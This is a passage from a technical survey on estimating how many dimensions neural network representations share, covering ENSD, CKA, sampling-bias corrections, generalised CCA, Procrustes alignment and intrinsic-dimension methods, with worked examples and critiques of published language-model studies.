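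Partial correlation also lowers the sum. If two networks each have ten directions of equal variance, matched in pairs with a correlation of 0.71, each squared correlation is about 0.5 and the ENSD is about 5. The ENSD would also be 5 if the networks shared five directions perfectly and each had five private ones. The table of overlaps w_ij² distinguishes these cases. Giaffar and colleagues used this table to compare the wiring from a fruit fly's smell receptors to two brain areas, and found one strongly overlapping pair of components and two weakly overlapping pairs.

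The formula also links the ENSD to *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), the similarity score that Kornblith and colleagues recommended over scores that ignore all invertible linear maps. In its linear form, CKA is tr(K_A K_B) divided by the square root of tr(K_A K_A) × tr(K_B K_B), which gives a value from 0 to 1. Writing each K as its trace times K̂ cancels the traces and leaves

CKA = ENSD / √(PR_A × PR_B).

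CKA is thus the ENSD divided by its largest possible value, which is the geometric mean of the two participation ratios. A CKA of 0.3 corresponds to an ENSD of 3 if both participation ratios are 10, and to 30 if both are 100. If A has ten directions of equal variance, and B has the same ten among a hundred of equal variance, the ENSD is 10, which correctly reflects that B contains all of A. The CKA is only 0.32, because B also has ninety directions that A lacks.

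Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, interpret the ENSD through linear readouts. They assign each input a random target value and fit a weighted sum of each network's units to these targets, with a penalty on large weights. The ENSD is the average dot product of the two networks' readouts over many sets of random targets, if each network's penalty is the sum of its squared eigenvalues divided by the sum of its eigenvalues. CCA corresponds to a penalty on the size of the readout instead of the weights, so a readout can amplify a faint direction without an extra penalty for the large weights this requires.

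This makes the ENSD the more natural measure of what a later layer with modest weights could extract from both networks. But real tasks are not random lists of numbers, and they may depend on the low-variance directions that the penalty suppresses.

### Synthetic tests

Giaffar and colleagues first tested the measure on tables built to share a known set of directions. Each table had ten directions, with variances that were either equal or fell off exponentially. They averaged the results over 100 random data sets:

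| Directions in common | Spectrum | ENSD | CCA count |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | Flat | 10 | 10 |
| All ten | Decaying | 3.4 | 10 |
| Five | Flat | 5 | 5 |
| The five with the most variance | Decaying | 3.1 | 5 |
| The five with the least variance | Decaying | 0.1 | 5 |

CCA recovers the number of shared directions in every case, while the ENSD weights them by the variance they carry. By the formula, the last two ENSD values should add up to the 3.4 in the second row, but they add up to 3.2. Rounding can't explain a gap that large, so the exact figures are less reliable than the pattern.

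A second test was closer to real data. Two tables of about 30 variables each depended on five shared latent variables, plus ten private ones in the first table and fifteen in the second. Giaffar and colleagues drew from 50 to 500 samples, set a random 20% or 80% of the entries to zero, and ran 50 experiments at each size. They compared the ENSD with the number of significant canonical correlations and with the rank that cross-validation chose for reduced-rank regression. The ENSD changed least with sample size and with the share of zeros, but it was always below five, the true number of shared latent variables.

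They attribute the shortfall to the unequal variance of the shared components, which an effective dimension is meant to reflect. If we ignore measurement noise and the zeroed entries, mixing the latent variables at random into 30 variables gives a population ENSD of only about 2. The expected estimate is about 2.9 from 50 samples and 2.1 from 500. The measure is therefore steady here, but well below the five planted variables. CCA with enough inputs is a better choice for an analyst who wants that count.

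Giaffar and colleagues also reanalysed recordings from the primate visual areas V1 and V2 that neuroscientists had earlier analysed with reduced-rank regression. The ENSD gave a similar pattern to the regression, with lower values, and took at most a tenth of the computing time because it needs no model fitting.

### When the ENSD is too high

The ENSD can exceed the smaller of the two participation ratios, so it can't be read as the number of one network's dimensions that the other shares. Suppose network A has 90% of its variance along one direction and the rest spread evenly over nine others, while network B has 50% along the same first direction and the rest spread evenly over the same nine. The participation ratios are 1.2 and 3.6, and the ENSD is 2.0. Giaffar and colleagues explain that directions which add little to one network's participation ratio can line up with high-variance directions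 of the other, which amplifies their contribution.

More seriously, the ENSD can exceed the number of directions that the networks share. Suppose two networks share ten directions with a variance of 1 each, and each also has 1,000 private directions with a variance of 0.01 each. Together, the private directions hold half of each network's variance and raise its participation ratio from 10 to 39.6. But they barely lower CKA, which is 0.99, because it depends on squared variances. The ENSD is the product of these two numbers, about 39, although the networks share only ten directions.

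Real layers often have a long tail of weak directions, so this case is plausible. Noise can produce the same tail. Giaffar and colleagues note that the participation ratio tends to be too high when data contain enough noise, and that the ENSD probably has the same problem. They also expect the ENSD to be insensitive to structure in low-variance directions, as CKA is. In the example, the overlap table would reveal the error, because only ten pairs of directions would overlap at all. An ENSD is therefore much easier to interpret alongside both participation ratios, the CKA and a CCA count.

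### The chance level

Two unrelated networks have a positive ENSD on any finite set of inputs. Averaging B's Gram matrix over all shuffles of its inputs makes the diagonal entries equal to each other and the off-diagonal entries equal to one another. The rows of a centred Gram matrix sum to zero, so the trace determines both values. The expected value of tr(K̂_A K̂_B) under the permutation null is therefore exactly 1/(n−1) for n inputs, whatever the two networks are.

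Shuffling leaves the participation ratios unchanged, so the expected CKA is √(PR_A × PR_B)/(n−1). Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, prove this formula for a uniformly random shuffle. Multiplying it by the geometric mean of the participation ratios gives

expected ENSD by chance = PR_A × PR_B / (n−1).

If both measured participation ratios are 100 and the CKA is 0.3, the ENSD is 30. With 1,001 inputs, the chance level is 100 × 100/1,000 = 10, a third of the measured value. With 301 inputs, the chance level would be 33, so an ENSD of 30 would be no evidence that the networks share any dimensions.

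The formula for CKA's expected value under shuffling is older than CKA's use on neural networks. Statisticians have long used the same score as the RV coefficient, and Josse and Holmes (2013), in *Tests of independence and Beyond*, credit the formula to work published in 1995. They also describe a simulation by Smilde and colleagues with 20 samples and two tables of 100 variables. As the true correlation between the tables rose from zero, the RV coefficient rose only from 0.85 to 0.99. The formula explains the starting value, since two tables of pure noise of this size have participation ratios of about 16, and 16/19 is 0.84.

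The chance level of the ENSD depends on the product of the two participation ratios, so doubling both ratios quadruples it, while the chance level of CKA only doubles. A rise in ENSD from one layer to the next, or from a small model to a large one, can therefore come entirely from higher dimension within each network. Shi and colleagues found that chance levels in real language models follow the participation ratio of each layer, which matters for the dispute over calibrated similarity scores.

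The permutation test described earlier gives the same p-value for the ENSD as for CKA, because the two differ only by a factor that shuffling does not change. A cut-off of two standard deviations above the mean is less reliable, because the null distribution is usually skewed. *Exact first moments of the RV coefficient by invariant orthogonal integration* (2022) derives the skewness of this distribution, which is proportional to the product of the skewnesses of the two spectra, and uses it to correct the usual normal approximation.

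Shuffling entries within a table is riskier than shuffling whole rows, because it changes the table's dimension. Giaffar and colleagues rewired one fly's connections at random while keeping the number of connections per cell and per smell channel. The rewired table had a higher participation ratio than the real one. This raised the ENSD between two flies above its value for the real data, even though the rewiring had destroyed the structure they shared.

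### Sampling bias in the participation ratio

The participation ratios in these formulas are estimates, and small samples make them too low. If the true ratio is 200 and the sample has 500 inputs and 1,000 units, the approximation given earlier puts the reciprocal of the naive estimate at 1/500 + 1/1,000 + 1/200 = 1/125, so the naive estimate is about 125.

The term for the inputs, 1/n, comes from the diagonal of the Gram matrix. The inverse of the participation ratio is the sum of all squared entries of K̂. The off-diagonal entries compare different inputs, and the sum of their squares estimates the true value. Each of the n diagonal entries compares an input with itself. If all inputs evoke responses of similar size, each diagonal entry is about 1/n, so their squares add up to about 1/n. The term for the units comes, in the same way, from multiplying a unit's responses by themselves.

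If a few inputs evoke much larger responses than the rest, the bias is worse. Chun and colleagues show that 1/n then becomes 1/(nψ), where ψ is roughly the fraction of inputs with large responses. If a tenth of the 500 inputs produced nearly all the activity, the 500 inputs would count as only 50, and the estimate would fall from 125 to about 38.

For layers with responses of even size, an analyst could simply solve the approximation for the true value. Chun and colleagues' correction does not need that assumption. It works on the numerator and the denominator of the participation ratio separately. Leaving centring aside, the steps are:

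1. For the numerator, take the squared response of one unit to one input, multiply it by the squared response of a different unit to a different input, and average over all such choices.
2. For the denominator, take two different inputs and two different units, multiply the four responses together, and average over all such choices.
3. Divide the first average by the second.

Since inputs and units are independent draws, each average is correct in expectation. Centring subtracts a mean estimated from the same inputs, so the full formulas also average over groups of three and four different inputs, and need at least four inputs. Computing these averages doesn't require a slow loop over every group, because the sum over pairs of different inputs is the sum over all pairs minus the sum over the diagonal, and similar expansions handle groups of three and four. The amount of computation grows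 with the size of the table at the same rate as for the naive estimate.

When the analyst records every unit of a layer, correcting for inputs is enough, and the products within a unit can be kept. Chun and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 with all 4,096 units. Correcting for inputs alone worked as well as correcting for both inputs and units, while correcting for units alone was no better than the naive estimate. They also used recordings from mouse, monkey and human visual areas, where both inputs and units are samples. There, the estimate corrected for both changed least as they varied the numbers of inputs and units.

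Some bias remains, because the ratio of two unbiased averages is not unbiased. The bias shrinks as the table grows, and it nearly vanishes when every input has the same average squared similarity to the others. The correction does not remove random error either. With few inputs, the corrected denominator can be close to zero or negative, which makes the estimate useless.

Chun and colleagues correct separately for measurement noise, using two trials with the same inputs and units. In each product, they take half of the responses from each trial, so noise that is independent between trials cancels on average. Slow drift that affects both trials alike does not cancel. Additive noise that units share within a trial is also a problem, because the denominator multiplies two units' responses to the same input from the same trial. Most artificial networks respond identically to repeated inputs,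 so they don't need this correction. It could help if the responses involve randomness, such as dropout, which switches off random units. But dropout in an earlier layer creates noise that units share within a trial.

### Correcting the ENSD

Finite samples affect the ENSD in two opposite ways. Chance agreement raises tr(K̂_A K̂_B) by about 1/n, while the same diagonal entries lower both participation ratios. If every unit is recorded and responses are of similar size, the argument above gives

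measured ENSD ≈ (t + 1/n) / ((1/PR_A + 1/n) × (1/PR_B + 1/n)),

where t is the value of tr(K̂_A K̂_B) for unlimited inputs and the participation ratios are the true ones. For two networks with true participation ratios of 100, this gives:

| Inputs | Measured participation ratio | Measured ENSD if the true value is 0 | If it is 30 | If it is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 25 | 33 | 50 |
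| 500 | 83 | 14 | 35 | 83 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 8 | 33 | 91 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 1 | 30 | 99 |

The estimates in the column for a true value of 30 hardly change as inputs are added, because the two errors nearly cancel. This probably explains part of the stability that Giaffar and colleagues observed. But that stability is misleading, because with 100 inputs an ENSD of 25 means that nothing is shared and 50 means that everything is. So a curve that stays flat as inputs are added is weak evidence that the estimate is right.

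Subtracting the chance level corrects only one of the two errors. In the earlier example, where both measured participation ratios are 100, the measured ENSD is 30 and there are 1,001 inputs, subtraction gives an ENSD of 20. Solving the approximation for the true values raises both participation ratios to 111 and gives an ENSD of about 25.

A more careful correction of ENSD combines existing corrections. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) corrects CKA for the sampling of both inputs and units, again by averaging over distinct ones. Multiplying the corrected CKA by the geometric mean of the corrected participation ratios gives a corrected ENSD. Neither paper takes this step, and there seems to be no published test of such an estimator, so an analyst should first try it on simulated tables with a known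 ENSD and a spectrum like that of the networks in question.

When every unit is recorded, the usual *debiased CKA*, which corrects only for inputs, can replace the fuller version. Shi and colleagues prove that its mean under shuffling is exactly 0 and its mean square is 2/(n(n−3)). With 1,001 inputs and corrected participation ratios of 111, the corrected ENSD of two unrelated networks would have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.16, so the estimate of 25 would be far larger than chance would produce.

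Recording only some of the units makes debiased CKA too low and reduces the ENSD by an even larger factor. In one simulated case from the work on alignment, two identical representations have 300 dimensions of equal variance, and 200 units are sampled from each. The expected debiased CKA is 0.40 instead of 1, even with unlimited inputs. Each participation ratio also falls from 300 to 120, and together these errors reduce the ENSD from 300 to 48. The corrected CKA stays close to 1 in these simulations.

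Limited inputs and units also affect how precisely similarity can be estimated, separately from bias. In *Centered Kernel Distance*, Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove an error bound for a distance closely related to CKA. The rate at which the error shrinks does not depend on the dimension of the input space, and they confirm this in random networks, trained networks and recordings from monkey visual cortex. The result is less useful for an ENSD, which scales the similarity, and therefore its error, by the participation ratios. An error of 0.01 in CKA becomes an error of one shared dimension if both participation ratios are 100, and five if both are 500.

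## Finding the subspace common to many networks

With three or more networks, "the shared dimension" is ambiguous, because a direction may occur in all of them or only some. Hasija, Lameiro and colleagues (2019), in *Determining the Dimension and Structure of the Subspace Correlated Across Multiple Data Sets*, give an example of three data sets in which every pair shares two directions but only one is common to all three.

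Comparing the networks two at a time would not reveal this, since very different structures give the same pairwise counts:

| Structure | Shared by each pair | Shared by all three | Shared by at least two |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same two directions everywhere | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One common direction, plus one more for each pair | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Two separate directions for each pair | 2 | 0 | 6 |

Imperfect correlation causes a second problem, because two networks can each share a direction with a third but not with each other. Suppose networks A, B and C each have a unit, with responses a, (a+c)/√2 and c respectively, where a and c are uncorrelated and have equal variance. With a correlation cut-off of 0.5, A shares a direction with B (their correlation is 0.71), and B shares one with C, but A and C share none. So the analyst has to compare all the networks at once.

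### Averaging the projection matrices

*Generalised canonical correlation analysis* (GCCA) extends CCA to any number of networks. It has several versions. The one most useful for counting dimensions takes four steps:

1. Give all M networks the same n inputs and centre each activation matrix.
2. For each network, compute an orthonormal basis Q for the columns, as in CCA, and form the projection matrix P = QQᵀ. Multiplying any list of n numbers by P gives the closest list that a weighted sum of the network's units can produce.
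3. Average the M projection matrices.
4. Compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the average.

Each eigenvector is a list of n responses, one per input. A linear readout from each network predicts this list and explains some share of its variance, R². The eigenvalue is the average R² across the networks.

With five networks, a direction present in all of them has an R² of 1 in each, so its eigenvalue is 1. A direction present in only one network and uncorrelated with the other four has R² values of 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, so its eigenvalue is 0.2. With two networks, a canonical correlation of ρ gives an eigenvalue of (1+ρ)/2, so the eigenvalues contain the same information as CCA.

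Values in between are harder to interpret. If k of the M networks share a direction, and each pair of those k has correlation ρ along it, the work of Hasija and colleagues implies an eigenvalue of (1 + (k−1)ρ)/M. With five networks, an eigenvalue of 0.6 could mean that three networks share a direction perfectly, or that all five share one with correlations of 0.5. The separate R² values distinguish these cases. They are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0 in the first case, and 0.6 for every network in the second. Hasija and colleagues use eigenvectors to identify which data sets share a direction. They stack the whitened units of all the data sets into one list and prove that, under certain conditions, a data set takes part in a shared direction only if the eigenvector's entries for its units are not all zero.

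Their three-set example shows why the eigenvalues alone are not enough. The direction common to all three sets has correlations of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6, and the three directions each shared by only one pair have correlations of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4. These correlations imply eigenvalues of 0.71, 0.60, 0.57 and 0.47, with no obvious gap between the first and the rest.

Without further assumptions, k of the M networks cannot by themselves produce an eigenvalue above k/M, because no R² can exceed 1. With five networks and unlimited inputs, any eigenvalue above 0.8 must therefore involve all five. But if all five correlate equally, the eigenvalue reaches 0.8 only when their correlations reach 0.75, so this cutoff will exclude many weaker directions that all five share.

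### Separating shared directions from noise

When inputs are few, chance agreement raises the eigenvalues, though less than in a comparison of two networks. In *Generalized Canonical Correlation Analysis*, Sørensen, Kanatsoulis and Sidiropoulos (2020) treat GCCA as finding the intersection of subspaces, and ask how many inputs are needed to identify that intersection when there is no noise. If each network has 100 common and 100 private directions, two networks need at least 300 inputs, three need 250 and five need 225. Adding networks helps because a direction is less likely to lie in five subspaces by chance than in two, but the requirement never falls below 200 inputs.

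The same advantage appears with noise. Let c be the number of directions in each network divided by the number of inputs. For M unrelated networks, random-matrix theory puts the largest eigenvalue of the average at about

(1 + (M−2)c + 2√((M−1)c(1−c))) / M,

provided that c is below (M−1)/M. Above that level, some eigenvalues must equal 1. For networks with 250 directions each, and leaving centring aside, this gives:

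| Inputs | Eigenvalues forced to equal 1: two networks | Five networks | Largest eigenvalue from noise: two networks | Five networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 200 | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| 400 | 100 | 0 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| 2,500 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| 25,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.29 |

With unlimited inputs, the last two columns would fall to 0.5 and 0.2, the values for a private direction. With only 1,000 inputs, an eigenvalue of 0.6 from five networks is not evidence that the networks share a direction.

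When the networks differ in width or have already been truncated, a permutation null replaces the formula. Shuffling the rows of each network's table independently gives a set of eigenvalues from which to take a threshold. The estimated number of shared dimensions is the number of eigenvalues from the unshuffled tables that exceed this threshold.

Comparing the k-th real eigenvalue with the k-th shuffled one can lead to accepting directions that are only noise. Winkler and colleagues found the same error in CCA. It is safer to compare every real eigenvalue with the largest shuffled one, or to remove the directions already found before testing the next.

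In *Angle-Based Joint and Individual Variation Explained*, Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2017) reduce each data set to a few principal directions, stack the resulting bases, and compute the squared singular values of the stack, which are the GCCA eigenvalues multiplied by M. They repeat the calculation on many draws of random subspaces with the same dimensions, record the largest squared singular value from each draw, and keep only the values from the real data that exceed the 95th percentile of these maxima. They also apply a second threshold, based on an estimate of how far noise could have tilted each subspace away from the true one.

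A direction that passes this kind of null test is shared by some of the networks, but not necessarily by all of them. With five networks and 25,000 inputs, a direction that two of them share perfectly has an eigenvalue of 0.4, well above the noise level of 0.29. To count the directions common to all five, the analyst must also check that every network's R² for each direction exceeds chance.

Feng and colleagues ran into this problem in data on 616 breast tumours, with separate tables for gene expression, copy number, proteins and mutations. Their thresholds suggested two common directions. But the mutation table varied too little along the second to pass its cut-off, so they dropped that direction. They then analysed the other three tables and found a direction common to all three. *Data Integration Via Analysis of Subspaces (DIVAS)* (2022) searches directly for subspaces that only some of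 the data sets share.

The number of principal components kept from each table in the initial reduction also affects how many shared directions are found. In a simulation by Feng and colleagues, two tables shared one direction, most of which lay in the third principal component of the second table. When they kept two components from each table, they found no shared direction. When they kept two from the first and three from the second, they correctly found one. When they kept three from each, they could not rule out a second shared direction.

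### A count across the layers of a language model

In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied GCCA with a permutation null to the layers of single language models. Their prompts paired descriptions with words and ended with a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", for which the model had to supply the word. The prompts covered 1,854 everyday objects. They recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt and compared the middle-to-late layers of each model.

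They summed the projection matrices instead of averaging them, which only multiplies the eigenvalues by the number of layers. They shuffled the rows of each layer independently 500 times and set a separate threshold for each position in the spectrum, at the 95th percentile of the shuffled eigenvalues in that position. The count was the number of real eigenvalues above their thresholds. The table gives the median over five runs with different example prompts:

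| Model | Units per layer | Layers compared | Shared dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8,192 | 42 | 1,180 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 16 | 1,250 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4,096 | 16 | 1,245 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 5,120 | 14 | 1,221 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3,584 | 7 | 1,292 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2,048 | 5 | 1,537 |

The counts barely changed between runs, ranging from 1,176 to 1,181 for Llama 3.1 70B. But they probably depend heavily on both the sample size and the estimator.

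Every layer in the table has more units than the 1,854 available inputs, so ordinary projection matrices, like CCA, would normally give perfect agreement for both real and shuffled data, and the count would be zero. Xu and colleagues added a small ridge penalty of 0.01 for numerical stability, which slightly shrinks the directions in which a layer varies little. The differences between real and shuffled eigenvalues may therefore come largely from this shrinkage.

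Another reason to doubt the count is that it is roughly the position where the real and shuffled spectra cross, which can move with the penalty and the number of inputs. The spectra cross because shuffling rows leaves the sum of the eigenvalues unchanged, so if the largest real eigenvalues exceed their shuffled counterparts, some of the smaller ones must fall below theirs.

Xu and colleagues chose 1,180 dimensions for Llama 3.1 70B and checked this choice by trying six others from 64 to 2,048. Alignment between layers stayed close to 1 up to 1,024 dimensions and dropped markedly at 2,048, which they took as support for their choice. However, 1,854 centred inputs span at most 1,853 dimensions, so the drop at 2,048 could come from the size of the sample.

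The evidence that the model uses the subspace is stronger. Removing it from the activations harmed the model's predictions much more than removing a random subspace of the same dimension, and keeping only the subspace preserved most of the performance. These results show that the subspace contains information the model needs. They do not establish 1,180 as the correct dimension, because smaller subspaces had similar though weaker effects.

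The figures above are best read as attempts to measure how much of a representation persists through one network. Even if the counts were correct, they would not measure what separate networks share. Each layer of these models adds its output to the activations it receives from the layer before, so neighbouring layers have much in common through copying alone. Shuffling destroys the copied part along with everything else, so a permutation test cannot distinguish copying from agreement. Comparisons between the models are also doubtful, because the number of layers ranges from 5 to 42 and the largest count comes from the model with the fewest layers.

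### Rotating the networks to their mean

*Generalised Procrustes analysis* (GPA) allows only rotations and reflections. It works as follows:

1. Centre each network's table and reduce it to the same number of columns, D, usually with PCA.
2. Take one table as a first guess at the mean.
3. Rotate every table to bring it as close as possible to the mean. If X is a table, G is the mean, and XᵀG has the singular value decomposition UΣWᵀ, the best rotation is UWᵀ.
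4. Recompute the mean from the rotated tables, and repeat step 3 until the fit stops improving.

Some analysts pad the narrower tables with zeros instead of using PCA. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) does this and also scales each table to the same overall magnitude so that no network dominates the mean.

The procedure finds a common space but does not estimate how many dimensions the networks share, because the analyst chooses D at the start. One way to estimate this number is to divide the variance of the networks' mean by their average variance along each direction of the common space. As with the GCCA eigenvalue, the ratio is 1 if the networks agree exactly and 1/M if they are uncorrelated and equally variable. The analyst should compute it on held-out inputs, since the rotations are fitted to make the networks agree. The analyst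 must still choose a cut-off to decide which directions count as shared. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026), for instance, uses a hand-picked rank for the consensus subspace.

Neuroscientists developed the closely related *shared response model* to align brain scans from different people. It approximates each network's responses by mapping a shared table with k columns into that network's space. Each network has its own map, which can rotate the table but not stretch it. The analyst chooses k and can compare values by how much variance the model explains on held-out inputs.

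Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Shared Representational Geometry Across Neural Networks*, applied the method to artificial networks. They trained 40 image classifiers, with ten small convolutional networks and ten ResNet18 networks for each of two image sets, CIFAR10 and CIFAR100. They fitted the maps on some images the networks had not seen in training and tested them on others. In the last hidden layer of the small networks, the shared table explained 91% of the variance for CIFAR10 and 89% for CIFAR100. It explained less in earlier layers and in ResNet18, so rotations account for only part of the differences between networks there.

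A shared subspace can have few dimensions and still account for a high share of the variance. CIFAR10 has ten classes, so the class averages span at most nine directions after centring. If most of the last layer's variance lies between classes, about nine shared directions could account for most of the 91%.

### How the allowed maps change the count

Like CCA, GCCA ignores how much variance a direction carries in each network. If a perfectly correlated direction accounts for half the variance in network A and a thousandth of the variance in network B, GCCA still gives it an eigenvalue of 1. After a Procrustes rotation that aligns the two directions, the ratio of variances is 0.54, barely above the 0.5 for two unrelated networks. An analyst could therefore count the direction as shared using GCCA and reject it using the Procrustes method, even with unlimited inputs.

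| Method | Maps allowed | What determines the dimension |
|---|---|---|
| GCCA | Any weighted sums of units | The number of eigenvalues above a null |
| Generalised Procrustes analysis | Rotations and reflections, after reduction to D columns | D, or a cut-off on the ratio of variances |
| Shared response model | Rotations from a shared space of k dimensions | k, which held-out variance can guide |

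More flexible maps can reveal more agreement on new inputs. In *Multi-way Representation Alignment*, Achara, Gaintseva and colleagues (2026) aligned encoders for up to ten languages and measured how often a sentence in one language retrieved its translation in another. With three languages, accuracy was 0.57 with GPA and 0.63 with GCCA, the more flexible method. With ten, it was 0.43 with GPA and 0.49 with GCCA. GCCA's higher accuracy suggests that the encoders share some directions but differ in how much variance lies along them.

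This flexibility can make GCCA less robust. When Achara and colleagues shuffled 75% of the training sentences in three languages at a time, GCCA lost more accuracy than GPA. GCCA was also not better on every task. In a test with images, text and speech, it placed matched items slightly further apart, with an average cosine distance of 0.744, compared with 0.729 for GPA.

The common space also depends on which networks the analyst includes. Achara and colleagues aligned two image classifiers whose training data differed so much that rotating one directly onto the other worked poorly. The match improved when they added other networks and aligned the pair through the common mean, and it kept improving as they added more. Adding networks can thus reveal agreement that a direct comparison misses. But the number of directions common to *all* networks can only stay the same or fall as the set grows,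 so any reported count should come with a list of the networks used.

### A plateau that came from the sample size

*Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, October 2026) used GPA to compare five small language models from different developers. Four are transformers, the usual design for language models: Qwen2.5-1.5B, Pythia-1.4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and OLMo-1B. The fifth, Mamba-1.4B, is a state-space model, which compresses the text so far into a state of fixed size. Each layer has 1,536 units in Qwen and 2,048 in the other four models.

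The researchers wrote two sets of 200 short inputs, with 20 in each of ten categories. They excluded code and non-English text from the main analysis, leaving 160 inputs per set. For each input, they averaged the final-layer activations over all tokens. They then split each set into five parts, fitted the PCA and the rotations on four parts (128 inputs), and tested them on the fifth (32 inputs).

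The test mapped one model's representation of a held-out input into the common space and looked for its nearest neighbour among another model's representations of the 32 held-out inputs. A match was correct if both points came from the same input, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time. With D = 100, the average accuracy over all 20 ordered pairs of models was 0.907 on the first set and 0.928 on the second. Separate linear maps for each pair reached 0.816 and 0.854.

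The advantage was limited to certain layers. On the first set, between a quarter and three quarters of the way through the models, GPA reached only 0.26 to 0.40, while the pairwise maps reached 0.56 to 0.67. The common space also depended on the type of text. When Gabriel and colleagues fitted it to prose and tested it on mathematical expressions, accuracy among ten candidates was 0.30, where chance is 0.10.

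Gabriel and colleagues then varied D. Accuracy rose with D and levelled off from 200 dimensions upward. They first interpreted this plateau as a property of the five models, but corrected that in the paper itself and attributed it to the sample size. Because 128 centred inputs have at most 127 directions with any variance, every component beyond the 127th was empty in the data used for fitting, and raising D further could not add information about how the models correspond. They concluded that they do not know how many dimensions the models share.

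The high accuracies still hold after this correction because they come from held-out inputs, but the estimated dimension does not. GCCA would not have estimated it any better from these data, because each model has far more than 127 units, so all 127 directions would normally have had an eigenvalue of 1.

Repeating the analysis with more inputs and seeing whether the plateau moves is a general way to check whether the sample size caused it. In this study, combining the prose inputs from both sets would give 320, so each fit could use 256 inputs and have up to 255 informative components. If accuracy then kept rising beyond D = 127, the original limit came from the sample. A first test with fewer inputs would take less computation. With 64 inputs per fit, a plateau caused by the sample should appear by D = 63.

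A plateau that stays in place as inputs are added is better evidence, but it may still reflect an easy test. Telling 32 inputs apart may take far fewer dimensions than the models share, and once accuracy is near its maximum, more shared directions can barely raise it. The analyst should therefore also enlarge the pool of candidates, or measure the held-out variance each added direction explains. If the plateau still moves upward, but more slowly than the number of inputs grows, weaker shared directions are probably becoming measurable, and the last value is only a provisional lower estimate.

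## Estimating shared dimension when the relation is nonlinear

The methods so far compare weighted sums of one network's units with weighted sums of another's. If the relation between the networks is curved, these linear counts can be too low or too high. Suppose each input has an angle t, with the angles spread evenly around a circle. Network A has two units that respond with cos t and sin t, and network B has two that respond with cos 2t and sin 2t. Every canonical correlation is zero, although A's responses determine B's exactly. If both networks trace the earlier closed curve with three frequencies, CCA counts six shared directions, although they share only one variable.

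To count common variables instead of directions, an analyst needs the manifold dimension.

### Dimension from neighbour distances

The maximum-likelihood estimator of Levina and Bickel (*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, 2004) uses several neighbours of each point. TwoNN (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, 2017) uses only the nearest two. Both assume that the points are spread evenly within each small neighbourhood.

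Suppose a point's nearest and second-nearest neighbours lie at distances r₁ and r₂. The nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of radius r₂. Volume in d dimensions grows as the d-th power of the radius, so the chance that the nearest neighbour is closer than r is (r/r₂)^d. The ratio μ = r₂/r₁ therefore exceeds x, for any x above 1, with probability x^(−d). For example, the ratio is above 2 for half of all points on a curve, but for only about one in a thousand in ten dimensions.

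It follows that log μ has an average of 1/d, which gives the estimate

d ≈ 1 / (average of log μ over all points).

For example, if five points have ratios of 1.05, 1.2, 1.4, 1.8 and 3.2, the logarithms average 0.46 and the estimate is 2.2. TwoNN can also estimate the dimension by fitting a straight line. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Neural Network Ensembles* explains that plotting −log(share of points with a larger ratio) against log μ should give a line through the origin with slope d. The analyst can leave the largest ratios out of the fit.

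The Levina–Bickel estimator applies the same reasoning to k neighbours. If T₁ to T_k are their distances from a point, then

d ≈ 1 / (average of log(T_k/T_i) for i from 1 to k−1).

With four neighbours at distances 1, 1.4, 1.7 and 2, the logarithms of the largest distance divided by each of the others are 0.69, 0.36 and 0.16, and the estimate is the reciprocal of their mean, 2.5. Estimates from single points vary widely and tend to be too high, so it is better to average the reciprocals of the estimates over all points and invert the result. TwoNN is the case with two neighbours, k = 2.

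A larger k makes the estimate less sensitive to noise but widens each neighbourhood, so the data may curve or change in density within it. Facco and colleagues suggest repeating TwoNN on random subsamples of different sizes. If the estimate stays about the same over a range of sizes, noise is probably not determining it in that range.

### Subtracting the dimension of the joined table

To get a shared dimension, the analyst places the two activation matrices side by side, so that each row holds both networks' responses to one input. Writing X⊕Y for this joined table, the shared dimension is

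d(X) + d(Y) − d(X⊕Y).

Suppose A's responses depend on variables u and v, and B's on v and w. The joined table then depends on all three variables, so adding the dimensions of A and B and subtracting that of the joined table gives 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, which counts the shared variable v. In both examples with the angle t, the same calculation gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. With ranks in place of intrinsic dimensions, it gives the number of independent directions that lie exactly in both linear subspaces.

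Basile, Acevedo and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Dimension Correlation*, divide this difference by the larger of d(X) and d(Y) to get a score, IdCor. They adapt the score from normalised mutual information, which measures how much information two variables share, by replacing entropy with intrinsic dimension. They interpret IdCor as the fraction of the higher-dimensional representation's features that can be predicted from the other representation. Multiplying IdCor by the larger dimension recovers the estimated number of shared dimensions.

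One of their examples uses points on the surface of a cylinder whose axis is y. The coordinates x and y together have dimension 2, z has dimension 1, and all three together have dimension 2. The IdCor between (x, y) and z is therefore (2 + 1 − 2)/2 = 0.5. The value is between 0 and 1 because z determines x up to sign but gives no information about y.

Basile and colleagues test significance by permutation, usually with 100 shuffles. Real dependence confines the joined points to fewer dimensions. The p-value is therefore (L+1)/(S+1), where S is the number of shuffled tables and L is the number of those with a lower estimated dimension than the real table.

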